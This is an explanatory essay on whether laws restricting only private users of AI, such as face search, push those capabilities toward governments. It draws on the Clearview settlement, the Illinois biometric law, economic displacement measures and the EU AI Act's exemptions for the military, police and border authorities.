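# Does regulating only private users of AI push risky capabilities toward the state?

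## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

Laws that restrict a technology often bind companies and private individuals but leave out the army, the security services, the police, or the firms that work for them. Lawmakers have done the same with artificial intelligence (AI), and face search is one example. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from public websites and sells a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of what is probably the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and five other groups sued Clearview. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars the company from opening its database to private businesses anywhere in the United States, with narrow exceptions, so a shop cannot buy the service to identify people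 who walk in. The court signed the order on 11 May 2022, according to the ACLU's page on the case. The same agreement "in no way limits" Clearview's work with federal agencies and their contractors. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, arranged to buy a year of the service for its intelligence staff. The deal covers 15 licences and more than 60 billion images, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen 'tactical targeting,' 'counter-network analysis' with Clearview AI*.

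These two facts don't establish that closing the private market sends the capability to the state, though it may. CBP might have bought the same 15 licences even if every shop in America had been free to buy licences too.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system in its own work. Clearview is a provider, CBP is a deployer, and the shop would like to become a deployer. Both definitions expressly include public authorities, so a police force that runs a face search is a deployer, just as a supermarket would be, and a ministry that builds its own system is a provider. Rules written for providers and deployers therefore cover the state unless another clause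 exempts it. Procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies, together with the rules and contract terms that govern it.

### Exemptions by user, by purpose and by contractor

A user exemption depends on who is using the technology. For example, the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act restricts lie-detector tests by employers, but its text on the US government's GovInfo site exempts federal, state and local government employers, whatever their reason for testing.

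A purpose exemption depends on what the system is used for. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body uses them. A private arms maker can therefore qualify, while a defence ministry is exempt only for systems used exclusively for those purposes.

A contractor exemption covers a private firm while it works for the government. For example, US federal law forbids making or selling devices designed mainly for secret eavesdropping, but the text on GovInfo exempts a person "under contract with" the federal government, a state or a local authority who is acting in the normal course of that government's activities.

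One statute can combine several of these. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the law behind the Clearview suit, forbids a "private entity" from collecting a scan of someone's face without first giving written notice and getting a signed release. Its definition of "private entity" leaves out state and local agencies, which is a user exemption. A later section exempts those agencies' contractors from the whole Act "when working for" them.

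Cornerstone Services, an Illinois company that supports people with disabilities, was receiving more than $23 million a year from a state agency when a former employee sued over its finger-scanning time clock. Cornerstone argued that the Act's exemption for government contractors protected everything it did for as long as it held a government contract. In *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, LLC* (2026), from NoticeRegistry's archive, an Illinois appellate court rejected that reading. It held that a firm with private business can still claim the exemption, but only for what it does within the scope of its government work. Had Cornerstone won, a company could have freed its entire private business from the Act by winning one small public contract, which would have given every firm with a biometric product a reason to seek one.

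### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that rules on private users push risky capabilities towards the state combines three claims: private use falls, government use rises because of those rules, and oversight is worse as a result. Any one of these claims can be false on its own.

A rule on private users can push capabilities toward the state only if it reduces private use, and private use may not fall much. Firms may ignore the rule or fall outside it. For example, the Illinois Act does not apply to financial institutions covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, and the ACLU settlement preserves the Act's exceptions, so a bank is treated differently from a shop.

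The claim is that government use of risky AI capabilities rises because only private users are regulated. Most of the difficulty is in showing that cause, since government use may rise for other reasons. A border agency with more money and a mandate for more enforcement will buy more tools in general, including face search.

Secrecy around a government system is a problem whether or not a rule on companies caused it. To show that the rule made oversight worse, one also has to compare the checks on the extra government use with the checks that would have applied to the private use it replaced, and the result is not obvious in advance. According to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*, CBP's contract requires Clearview to hand over monthly records of who logged in and how many searches they ran, and to pass a security authorisation before it handles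 sensitive information. A shop with a subscription would not have faced those federal contract terms. But Biometric Update found no published privacy assessment specific to the agency's use of Clearview.

The distinction matters for policy. If restricting companies increases government use, lawmakers who restrict only companies get less protection than they expect, and may shift use to a worse kind of user. If it doesn't, weak oversight of the state is still a reason to regulate the state, but not a reason to leave companies unregulated.

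### Displacement and the composition effect

Displacement is a rise in government use caused by a restriction on private use. It is easy to confuse with a rise in government's share of total use. Suppose private users account for 80 uses of a technology and government for 20. If a ban takes private use to zero, government's share rises from 20% to 100%, even if government use stays at 20.

| | Private use | Government use | Total | Government share |
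|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| After, government use unchanged | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| After, government use rises because of the ban | 0 | 36 | 36 | 100% |

In the middle row, the government's share rises from 20% to 100% although no agency has run any extra searches. This is a composition effect, meaning the share rose only because all other searches stopped. The bottom row contains real displacement, and the government's share there is also 100%. So a headline reporting that the state is now the only customer for some tool fits both rows, and a reader can't tell from it which one happened.

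Average wages can mislead in the same way. A Dallas Fed explainer gives the example of three workers, the lowest paid of whom loses his job in the pandemic. Average hourly pay then rises more than 18%, from $16.61 to $19.66, although neither of the two who kept their jobs got a raise. *The Illusion of Wage Growth* (Crust, Daly and Hobijn, 2020) found the same effect nationally. US wage growth accelerated in the spring and summer of 2020 almost entirely because low-wage workers lost their jobs, while pay for those still employed was flat.

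The displacement ratio measures the size of the real effect. It is the rise in government use that a restriction causes, divided by the fall in private use it causes. In the bottom row, government use rises by 16 and private use falls by 80, so the ratio is 16/80, or 0.2. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage in a similar way, as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them.

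A ratio of 0 means the ban moved no use to government. A ratio of 1 means government took up everything that private users gave up, so total use is unchanged. The ratio can also be negative. If the ban shrank the market so much that agencies found less to buy, and their use fell from 20 to 12, the ratio would be −0.1. Cheverton (2025) raises roughly this concern in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*. She argues that civil rules that formally exempt the military could still limit the tools available to it, or raise their cost by reducing economies of scale. Her argument is a forecast rather than a measurement, and PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper, but it is still a reason not to assume that the ratio is positive.

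At a ratio of 0.2, the total number of uses falls from 100 to 36, but some uses do more harm than others. A shop that searches for someone can throw them out, while a border agent can have them detained. If each government use does *w* times the harm of a private one, the ban removes 80 units of harm and adds 16*w*, so it reduces harm overall only while *w* is below 5. Anyone who thinks state use is ten times as dangerous should therefore expect the ban to increase harm even at a ratio of 0.2. The ban could still reduce harm at a ratio of 1 for those who think courts and legislatures restrain the state better than the market restrains shops. Because *w* depends heavily on oversight, an answer must include the claim about oversight even when the quantities are known.

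### Evidence that could tell them apart

At minimum, an answer needs the amount of government use before and after the rule, not just the government's share of total use. Even a change in that amount can be hard to interpret. According to Biometric Update's account of the procurement records, CBP placed two orders with Clearview in June 2025, for $30,000 and $15,000, and the 2026 contract is worth $225,000, five times the two orders combined. That rise may not be displacement, because the settlement was already three years old when CBP placed the 2025 orders, and the agency's budget for targeting operations grew from about $277 million to $315 million between the two fiscal years. Spending is also a poor measure of the number of searches, which is presumably what people care about.

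A rise that began before the rule and continued at the same pace after it counts against displacement. A long delay between the rule and the rise weakens the case for displacement but doesn't rule it out, since a company that has lost its private customers may need years to build a government business. The starting date can also be uncertain. The ACLU settlement refers to a time before Clearview stopped serving private customers, so the company had already left that market when it signed. A study that counted from the court order would treat part of any effect as having happened before the restriction.

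An answer also has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and the best evidence for that is a comparison place that never adopted it. In the earlier example, government use rises from 20 to 36. Suppose that in a similar state with no ban, private use did not change over the same years but government use rose from 20 to 30, because both states had the same crime scare or federal grants. The ban can then account for only the difference between a rise of 16 and a rise of 10, so the displacement ratio drops from 0.2 to 6/80, or 0.075.

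The comparison also has to account for other causes that affect only one of the places or that begin at the same time as the rule. Budget changes are the most common. A war can multiply military demand for a technology within months, whatever the rules on its civilian use, and an election can bring in a government that wants more policing and fewer limits on it. If a legislature restricts companies in the same year that it doubles the police technology budget, the effect of the extra money will look like an effect of the restriction in a before-and-after comparison.

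Banking research shows what a good answer looks like. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) asked whether tighter rules on American banks after the financial crisis had pushed mortgage lending to "shadow banks", lenders that take no deposits and so fall outside traditional bank regulation. The shadow banks' share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, but it could have risen just because banks lent less, even if shadow banks lent no more. So the economists compared counties whose banks were more and less exposed to four specific regulatory changes. In the more exposed counties, shadow banks gained share and also lent more, and the timing fitted the rule changes. The economists then tested the main rival explanation, better online lending technology. Using a model, they estimated that regulation accounted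 for about 60% of shadow-bank growth and technology for about 30%.

That 60% is the share of the newcomers' growth that regulation explains. A displacement ratio would instead measure how much of the banks' lost lending the newcomers replaced, and on that point Buchak and colleagues report only that shadow banks "partially filled these gaps". In the two-state example, the ban explains 6 of the 16 extra government uses, or 37.5% of the growth, which is five times the displacement ratio of 0.075.

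Researchers are unlikely to get evidence this clean about government AI. The county comparison was possible because American lenders report the vast majority of mortgage applications, with the lender's name and the property's location. Congress, by contrast, funds CBP's targeting work in one broad sum, and the particular tools usually appear only in procurement records or internal budget papers. Intelligence agencies disclose less. A nationwide rule such as the Clearview order also leaves no American state without it to serve as a comparison, so a researcher would have to look abroad, or find agencies and suppliers that the rule affected to different degrees. Documents can make up for some of this. A seller might tell investors in a letter that it turned to government because private sales had become illegal, or an agency memo might give the seller's new price as the reason to buy. Either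 document would tie a particular purchase to a particular rule, which totals cannot do.

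## Why might a rule on companies raise government use, and when would it lower it?

A law that stops shops from using face search gives the police no new reason to search for faces. It will raise government use only if it also changes what agencies can get, for example by making the product cheaper or giving its seller a stronger reason to seek their business. A ban on private customers can also lower government use, by making the product more expensive for agencies or unavailable to them.

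### Sellers, staff and investors turn to the customers who remain

Suppose a company has enough engineers to install ten systems a year. It installs six for private firms and four for public agencies, which asked for seven. If private use is banned, the company can fill the agencies' three remaining orders. Government use rises by 3 and private use falls by 6, so the displacement ratio is 0.5. If the agencies had asked for only four systems, they would have had no remaining orders to fill, and the ratio would be 0.

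Even then, the company has engineers and salespeople left idle because it can no longer sell to shops. It can send the salespeople to police departments, have the engineers add features that agencies ask for, or cut its price. This may create new government demand, but more slowly than filling waiting orders, because an agency has to find both a budget and a use for the product.

The waiting-list effect should also fade, because without the ban, a company with more orders than it could fill would probably have hired more engineers and installed the agencies' three extra systems a year or two later. The ban brings those systems forward. The effect lasts longer if the company is short of something that is slow to obtain, such as rare specialists or advanced chips.

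Pollution economists have studied a similar shift within firms. Samy Soliman (2020) calls it "intrafirm leakage" when a company moves emissions from plants covered by a rule to plants outside it. The US Clean Air Act gives companies a reason to do this because some of its rules apply only to plants in the most polluted counties. An AI company with commercial and government divisions is in a comparable position, except that some of its assets already serve both divisions and would not need to be moved.

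Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, build this distinction into a model of Chinese face-recognition companies. An engineer writing police software can't write software for shops at the same time, but both products can use the same data and trained algorithms. Police work could therefore hold back a company's commercial work or help it. They compared firms whose police contracts came from areas with many surveillance cameras with those whose contracts came from areas with few. Over three years, the contracts that gave access to more data led to about two more commercial products per firm and to more government software as well, so the shared data mattered more than the competition for staff.

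That result concerns how government work affects commercial work, but the effect of a ban on private use depends on how commercial work affects government work. In the model, losing the commercial market would raise government output by freeing engineers to work on police software, but lower it by cutting off any data that private customers supplied. Chinese police cameras collect far more footage of faces than private firms do, so a face-recognition company there might lose little. A company that improves its product by studying how millions of private customers use it would lose more.

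Workers and investors may follow sellers into government work. If no private firm can use face search, an engineer who knows only that skill may join a police contractor, and an investor who still believes in the technology has to back companies with public customers. But the engineer could instead move to medical imaging, and the investor could leave the field. Cheverton counts such departures among the dangers to defence, because civil rules may change which skills the market offers and which problems AI workers want to work on.

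### A government contract as a legal shelter

A contractor exemption gives companies a motive to seek government work even when they have no spare capacity. Suppose a company wants to build a product from data that the law forbids private firms to collect. It can collect the data lawfully if it finds a public body that will sign a contract. The company may offer a very low price because it also gains legal protection, and the agency ends up with a tool it had never planned to buy. How often this happens depends on how much the contract protects. Since the Cornerstone ruling, an Illinois contract protects only the work done under it.

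Protection from lawsuits can have a similar but weaker effect. In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Crews (2026) points out that federal agencies agree to cover the legal losses of some AI contractors. A company with that protection has a reason to prefer selling to an agency over a private customer, even if it may legally sell to both. New liability rules for private sales would strengthen that preference.

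Companies that depend on government orders will then lobby to keep the exemption. Lobbying doesn't raise government use directly, but it can stop a legislature from ending the exemption later. According to Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, police agencies and private companies persuaded European lawmakers to put wide exceptions into the AI Act. Governments lobbied too, and Investigate Europe describes a campaign by member states, led by France, to weaken the law. But this lobbying took place before the Act bound anyone, so the Act can't have made those companies dependent on the state. The lobbying is good evidence that sellers and agencies want exemptions, but it does little to show that restrictions create the lobby.

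### What the state loses when the civilian market closes

Private customers also help pay for products the state uses. Suppose a product costs 10 to develop and almost nothing to copy. Private customers would pay 8 in total and the state would pay 6, so a company builds it for the combined 14. If private use were banned, the state's 6 would not cover the development cost, and no company would build the product unless the state paid 4 more.

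Now suppose the state would have paid up to 12. The product stays on the market after the ban, and government use need not change, because the agencies already had as much as they wanted. Their bill may go up, since the seller can no longer recover any of the cost from private customers. Government use rises only if the seller previously lacked the capacity to serve every agency that wanted the product.

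| Most the state would pay | Was the seller short of capacity? | After the ban on private use | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 6 does not cover 10, so nobody builds the product | Falls to zero |
| 10 (the original 6 plus 4 more) | No | The state pays the whole cost | Unchanged, at a higher price |
| 12 | No | The product survives | Unchanged |
| 12 | Yes | The seller serves agencies that had been waiting | Rises |

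This mechanism raises government use only if the state is willing to cover the whole cost alone and private customers had been limiting the state's use by taking up the seller's capacity or bidding up the price. If the state won't cover the cost, its use falls. If it will, but private customers had not been limiting its use, nothing changes except perhaps the price.

Private customers can help the state by sharing the large cost of training an AI model. But they also compete with it for the chips needed to run the model and the skilled staff needed to install it when these are scarce.

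The effect also depends on when the ban comes. Once the company has spent the 10, it will keep selling as long as the state's payments cover upkeep. If upkeep is 2, a state that pays 6 is enough. A ban on an established product is therefore unlikely to take it away from the state, while a ban before development may mean that nobody builds it. Even with an established product, the company may later decide not to build the next version, which would cost another 10.

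Governments do sometimes pay the missing 4. After the attacks of 2001, drug companies told Washington that they made few treatments for chemical, biological and nuclear attack because these had no significant commercial market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Congress responded in 2004 by guaranteeing a market, setting aside $5.593 billion over ten years to buy such treatments, according to Kadlec's *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*. No ban had closed this market, since private demand had never existed. The episode still fits the illustration, because companies held back while the state offered too little, and Congress had to commit billions to change that.

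Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely in other drug research. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, found that a 1% larger potential market brings 4% to 6% more new drugs in a category. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found an increase of only 0.23%, roughly one-twentieth as much. The gap may be partly because Acemoglu and Linn included generic copies, while Dubois and colleagues looked at new active substances. Both studies found that smaller markets bring fewer products, but neither is much help in predicting the effect of a ban that removes 8 of 14 units of revenue at once. Dubois and colleagues also estimate that one new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue, so the whole BioShield fund would pay for about two.

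Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at the British defence ministry, applies the lost-market argument to AI and defence in a June 2025 paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She thinks civilian rules affect the military despite exemptions because AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military or security uses. For example, limits on AI in policing could shrink the market for covert surveillance and for software that finds patterns in intelligence data, raising the price defence agencies pay. Rules on general-purpose models could also change the models that military tools depend on.

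She also describes effects unrelated to market size. Courts may interpret civil laws in ways that make defence bodies liable for harm outside combat. A public register could list the commercial model underneath a secret military system, which would help an enemy who read it. Suppliers will pass on the cost of complying with rules that differ from country to country. However, she expects defence agencies to save money by adopting technical standards and safety tools that civilian companies have already developed.

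The paper sorts these risks by how urgently defence officials should address them, but does not estimate their size or name a project that a civil rule made more expensive. Cheverton urges companies with dual-use products to make their views known to lawmakers. That advice suits her sponsor, PrimerAI, though the Atlantic Council says that donors do not determine its conclusions. Her economic argument holds up whether or not readers trust either organisation, because it follows from the cost illustration. It is not known how many AI products depend on private customers in this way.

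### Who expects the state to gain

The CEI and several European digital-rights groups all expect laws with exemptions to leave the state stronger. But the CEI wants far fewer rules on companies, while the European groups want the rules to cover security agencies too.

*Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), complains that two American proposals of March 2026, one from the White House and one from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would put new duties on AI companies but contain little about federal use. Its argument rests mainly on the state's power as a customer. Agencies fund research, sign contracts and take on legal risk, so companies build what agencies want. The CEI's *Misalignment by design* adds that AI makes it much cheaper to monitor and classify people, which will put officials under pressure to do so.

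Neither of these results from restricting private users. Agencies would have the same money and the same temptation if Congress never regulated a single company. The CEI is therefore arguing for limits on government, and most of its argument would hold even if the displacement ratio were zero. Crews comes closer to a causal claim when he argues that the cost of complying with new rules falls hardest on small firms, while public-private partnerships favour a few dominant ones. The state might find such an industry easier to steer, but that wouldn't necessarily lead agencies to use more AI, and Crews offers no figures on whether it would.

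The European groups' argument relies on the legal shelter that the national security exemption provides. Fanucci and Connolly wrote *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* while the EU was still negotiating the Act. They repeat a warning from Fanucci's organisation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, that systems banned as too dangerous could be "resuscitated" or "recycled" for national security. A company would relabel its banned product as a national security tool and offer it to a security service. That would be displacement if the service would not otherwise have bought it. In Computer Weekly, another critic, Jakubowska, calls the exemption "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for companies as well as countries.

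Some of the groups' other examples involve no private user. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a post by a Slovenian member of the European Digital Rights network, warns that the authorities could put a protest under AI surveillance and cite national security to avoid the stricter rules for police. This could be a serious gap in the law, but the state is the user with or without the loophole, which only changes the rules that apply to it. The problem doesn't come from a ban on companies, so repealing one wouldn't solve it.

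Cheverton and the European groups could both be right about the same law. The groups' warning about recycling concerns existing systems, whose development is already paid for and whose only remaining buyer may be a security service. Cheverton's warning about cost applies most strongly to systems that haven't been built yet. A ban could therefore push existing products toward the state while making new ones scarcer.

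### Estimates from other markets

Economists have studied shifts from regulated firms to exempt ones, but apparently not from private users to the state. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, argues that the common practice of exempting small firms from a rule shifts harmful activity to them. He cites evidence that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this worsened air pollution. In his model, though, total harm can rise or fall, because a factory that shrinks to escape a rule pollutes more per unit but makes fewer units.

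For steel under the EU's carbon market, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative leakage estimate of 25% to 30%, or much higher unless environmental efficiency improves. That corresponds to a displacement ratio of at least 0.25 to 0.3. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie simulated a cap on emissions from California's electricity. When the cap exempted power producers in other states, it achieved about a third of the cuts of a complete cap, at more than twice the cost per ton. Only some of the missing two-thirds is displacement, meaning pollution that moved to exempt producers. Some is pollution that those producers were already causing and that a complete cap would have cut.

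These figures are probably too high as a guide to private and government use of AI. In steel and electricity, the exempt party is another seller, so when a regulated steelworks raises its price, its customers can buy from an exempt one. A user exemption applies to the buyer instead, and a shop's loss of face search does not give the border agency a reason to look for shoplifters. The main exception is when the private user can hand the task to the state. If shopkeepers who may no longer search for a suspect's face send the footage to the police, and the police run the search, government use rises almost one for one with the cases handed over. The displacement ratio then depends on how many requests the police accept, even if the seller never looks for a new customer.

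## How does the EU AI Act treat the military, security services and police?

The European Union's AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses. It covers police and border authorities, with exceptions, and in several places sets stricter requirements for public bodies than for companies. Any push of risky capabilities towards the state therefore depends on which part of the state is buying. An intelligence service can buy a face-search system that the Act forbids to everyone else, while the police face a ban on live face recognition that doesn't apply to shops.

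### The exemption for military and national security purposes

Article 2(3) contains the exemption and Recital 24 explains it. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they aren't binding on their own. *Article 2 Scope*, an online copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has both texts.

The first of the article's three paragraphs preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. The second exempts AI systems "where and in so far" they are sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The third exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose results are used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, such as a foreign company's image analysis system whose results go only to a European army.

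The words "in so far" make the exemption depend on the activity, so the same product can be exempt for one customer and covered for another. The second paragraph also applies "with or without modification", so an intelligence service can use an unmodified commercial product for national security without being subject to the Act.

The word "exclusively" restricts sellers more than it restricts agencies. Under Recital 24, a company that markets a system for both national security and policing must make it comply with the Act, but an intelligence service that buys the system may use it for national security without following the Act. A company can therefore offer a product the Act bans to an intelligence service alone, but not to the police as well.

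This is the recycling that European digital-rights groups warned about, and it is where the Act could most directly cause displacement. But the seller can't offer that version to any other EU customer. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that companies supplying both security agencies and other customers will have to develop two systems, one that complies and one that doesn't, and that the security-only system may not be profitable. Security agencies may also lack the money and skills to build such systems without industry. She gives no sales figures, and her argument is weakest for a product that a company has already developed for customers outside Europe. The company has then already paid most of the development cost, and a version for one European intelligence service might need little extra work.

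The exemption depends on purpose, so it covers private bodies too. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a private operator that an intelligence agency has asked to run live face recognition to gather intelligence, a use that falls outside the Act. This works much like a contractor exemption but covers only the security work, similar to how the Illinois exemption has worked since the Cornerstone ruling.

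In other respects the Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It uses the EU Court of Justice's definition of national security, which is protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts don't qualify. The Act still covers work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, even when it concerns threats to public security. It also covers the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court can settle what the exemption means.

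The distinction between national and public security is hard to apply. As Vogiatzoglou explains, the Court separates them by how serious and specific the threat is. National security involves a grave threat that is present or foreseeable, while public security involves the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. A company has to decide which rules apply when it puts a system on the market, before anyone knows what threats the buyer will use it against. Terrorism can count as either, and intelligence services increasingly work with the police. Under the Commission's reading, the Act would still cover ordinary protest policing. But if police cited national security to use AI surveillance on a protest, as digital-rights groups fear, someone would have to find out and then challenge the government's use of that label.

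### When an exempt system returns to civilian work

Under Recital 24, a military AI system falls under the Act as soon as anyone uses it for policing, humanitarian or other civilian purposes, even temporarily. The body using it this way must make sure it complies, and the Commission expects that body to check before the new use begins.

The Act bans some uses of AI and allows others, called high-risk, only under strict conditions. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and put it through a conformity assessment, which formally shows that it meets the requirements. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think that a military system reused in a prison or during a riot would probably count as high-risk. They ask what would guarantee that anyone meets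 the high-risk requirements for a system built in secret for an army.

*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) raises the same doubt. Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights told Besliu that a check at the point of civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, disputed the idea that nobody governs military AI. Defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. But meeting those standards doesn't show that a system is suitable for civilian use. For example, a certificate that a system reliably finds vehicles on a battlefield is no evidence that it identifies faces equally well across the population of a city.

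The Act's document-sharing rules may not help a police force that borrows a military system. Under Article 25, a body that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can take on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then share technical documentation, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be made high-risk. A defence supplier could presumably put such a clause in its contract. The police force would then have to prove compliance without the records it needs.

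No single EU institution has the authority to track these systems either. Besliu looked at two projects paid for by the European Defence Fund, which supports joint military research. HENSOLDT takes part in an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and Indra leads a €13.5 million project on automating the response to cyber incidents. Both companies also develop dual-use AI. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund's role ends with research and development. HENSOLDT said that neither its mission computers nor its military sensors had gone into civilian use. Besliu shows that nobody is in a position to notice if technology from these projects moves into civilian use, but does not show that this has happened.

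### Police and border authorities

Police forces are inside the Act, and its strictest rule on face recognition applies only to law enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act as amended in July 2026. Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of live face recognition, and similar ways of identifying people at a distance, in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. There are three exceptions:

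- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack that is under way or foreseeable
- finding a suspect in a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, counts 16 offences on the list, including a loosely worded entry for "environmental crime".

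Even then, a police force can use the cameras this way only if its country has passed a law allowing it. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency it can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, it must stop at once and delete the results. It may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person it is looking for, and it must notify two regulators each time. According to the European Commission, Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that may let them choose not to apply some of these rules.

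The rules are looser for searches of recorded footage. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes live systems, which capture, compare and identify at once, from systems that work later on material such as CCTV recordings. For a targeted search of recordings for a suspect, Article 26(10) lets the police ask for approval up to 48 hours after they begin. They need no approval to make the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person remain unlawful.

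The Act restricts border authorities less than the police. Its ban on live recognition applies only to law enforcement purposes, and *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors European policing, finds that the Act leaves mass biometric surveillance possible for immigration, asylum and border control.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition, meaning software that infers feelings or intentions from a face, voice or other bodily data, applies to public and private users alike. It covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so police officers may use the software on suspects and border guards may use it on travellers. Investigate Europe presents this as a privilege for the authorities and reports that companies may no longer analyse shoppers' buying intentions, but the ban, in Article 5(1)(f), does not stop shops from studying their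 customers. It does apply to a police force that wants to monitor its own officers.

The Act does, however, let police and border authorities keep more secret than other public bodies. Providers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them, must register in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. Article 49(4) puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section, which only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. A journalist could look up a ministry's system for deciding on benefits but not a police force's system for recognising faces.

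The EU's own large databases for policing and migration have a longer transition. Under Article 111(1), their AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. Statewatch overstates this by calling it a total exemption until 2030, because the bans in Article 5 already apply to the databases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July 2026 amendments, rewrote Article 111(2) but did not change Article 111(1). According to Statewatch, eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, is building tools to profile travellers.

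The same regulation added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to handle such material. The recitals give the example of authorities that generate it to investigate crime. The exception can also cover people outside the state who test whether a model's safeguards work.

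### Duties that most companies escape

The Act also puts burdens on public bodies that most private firms don't face. Before using AI for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to a regulator. Private firms that provide public services must do the same. Other companies must do so only if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance.

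Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, which a private employer with the same software does not have to do. They may not use a system that its provider has failed to register.

The 2026 amendments leave a larger difference between private and public users for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. According to the recitals, selling one unit before the duties begin also exempts later units of the same model. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2031, a company could still lawfully use an unchanged recruitment tool from 2027 that had never met the high-risk requirements, but a ministry could not.

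These rules give companies a reason to avoid selling to ordinary public bodies. A supplier can keep selling an older product unchanged to private firms, but must bring it up to standard to keep selling it to town halls and police forces. If this affects sales at all, it should lower the displacement ratio for those parts of the state, and could make it negative.

Article 5(1)(e) also bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. The ban applies to both sellers and users, with no exception for law enforcement. A company that loses its private customers because of the ban therefore can't sell to the police instead, as Clearview could under its American settlement.

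### One face-recognition product and four customers

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. It also offers a module that infers emotions and a database of faces that the company keeps expanding by scraping the web. The table shows how the Act treats each part once the high-risk duties apply.

| Customer | Live face matching | Emotion module | Scraped database |
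|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, on its customers | High-risk duties | High-risk duties | Banned |
| Employer, on its staff | High-risk duties; staff must know | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned |
| Police force, on the public | Banned, with three exceptions | High-risk duties | Banned |
| Intelligence service, for national security | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | Outside the Act if the company sells that version for nothing else |

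The shop appears to be the least restricted in using live matching, but data protection law also applies to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. A shop can hardly get consent from every passer-by, so it may be unable to use the cameras at all. In that case, the GDPR closed the private market years before the AI Act.

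If the shop ran live matching on behalf of the police, the ban on police use would apply, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done for the authorities. But the shop can hand over its recordings after a theft, and the police can search them under the looser rules for recorded footage. The Act thus still lets private users pass a task to the state, although it requires a link to a specific offence.

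An employer that installs the cameras must tell its workers and their representatives, and it can't use the emotion module to judge the workers' mood. The European Commission explains that this ban applies whether or not the seller's terms ruled out such use.

The police face fewer legal restrictions on using the emotion module than on live matching. A force could buy the module for interviews, subject to the high-risk duties, but would need a national law and an approval to look for a burglar on a live camera feed.

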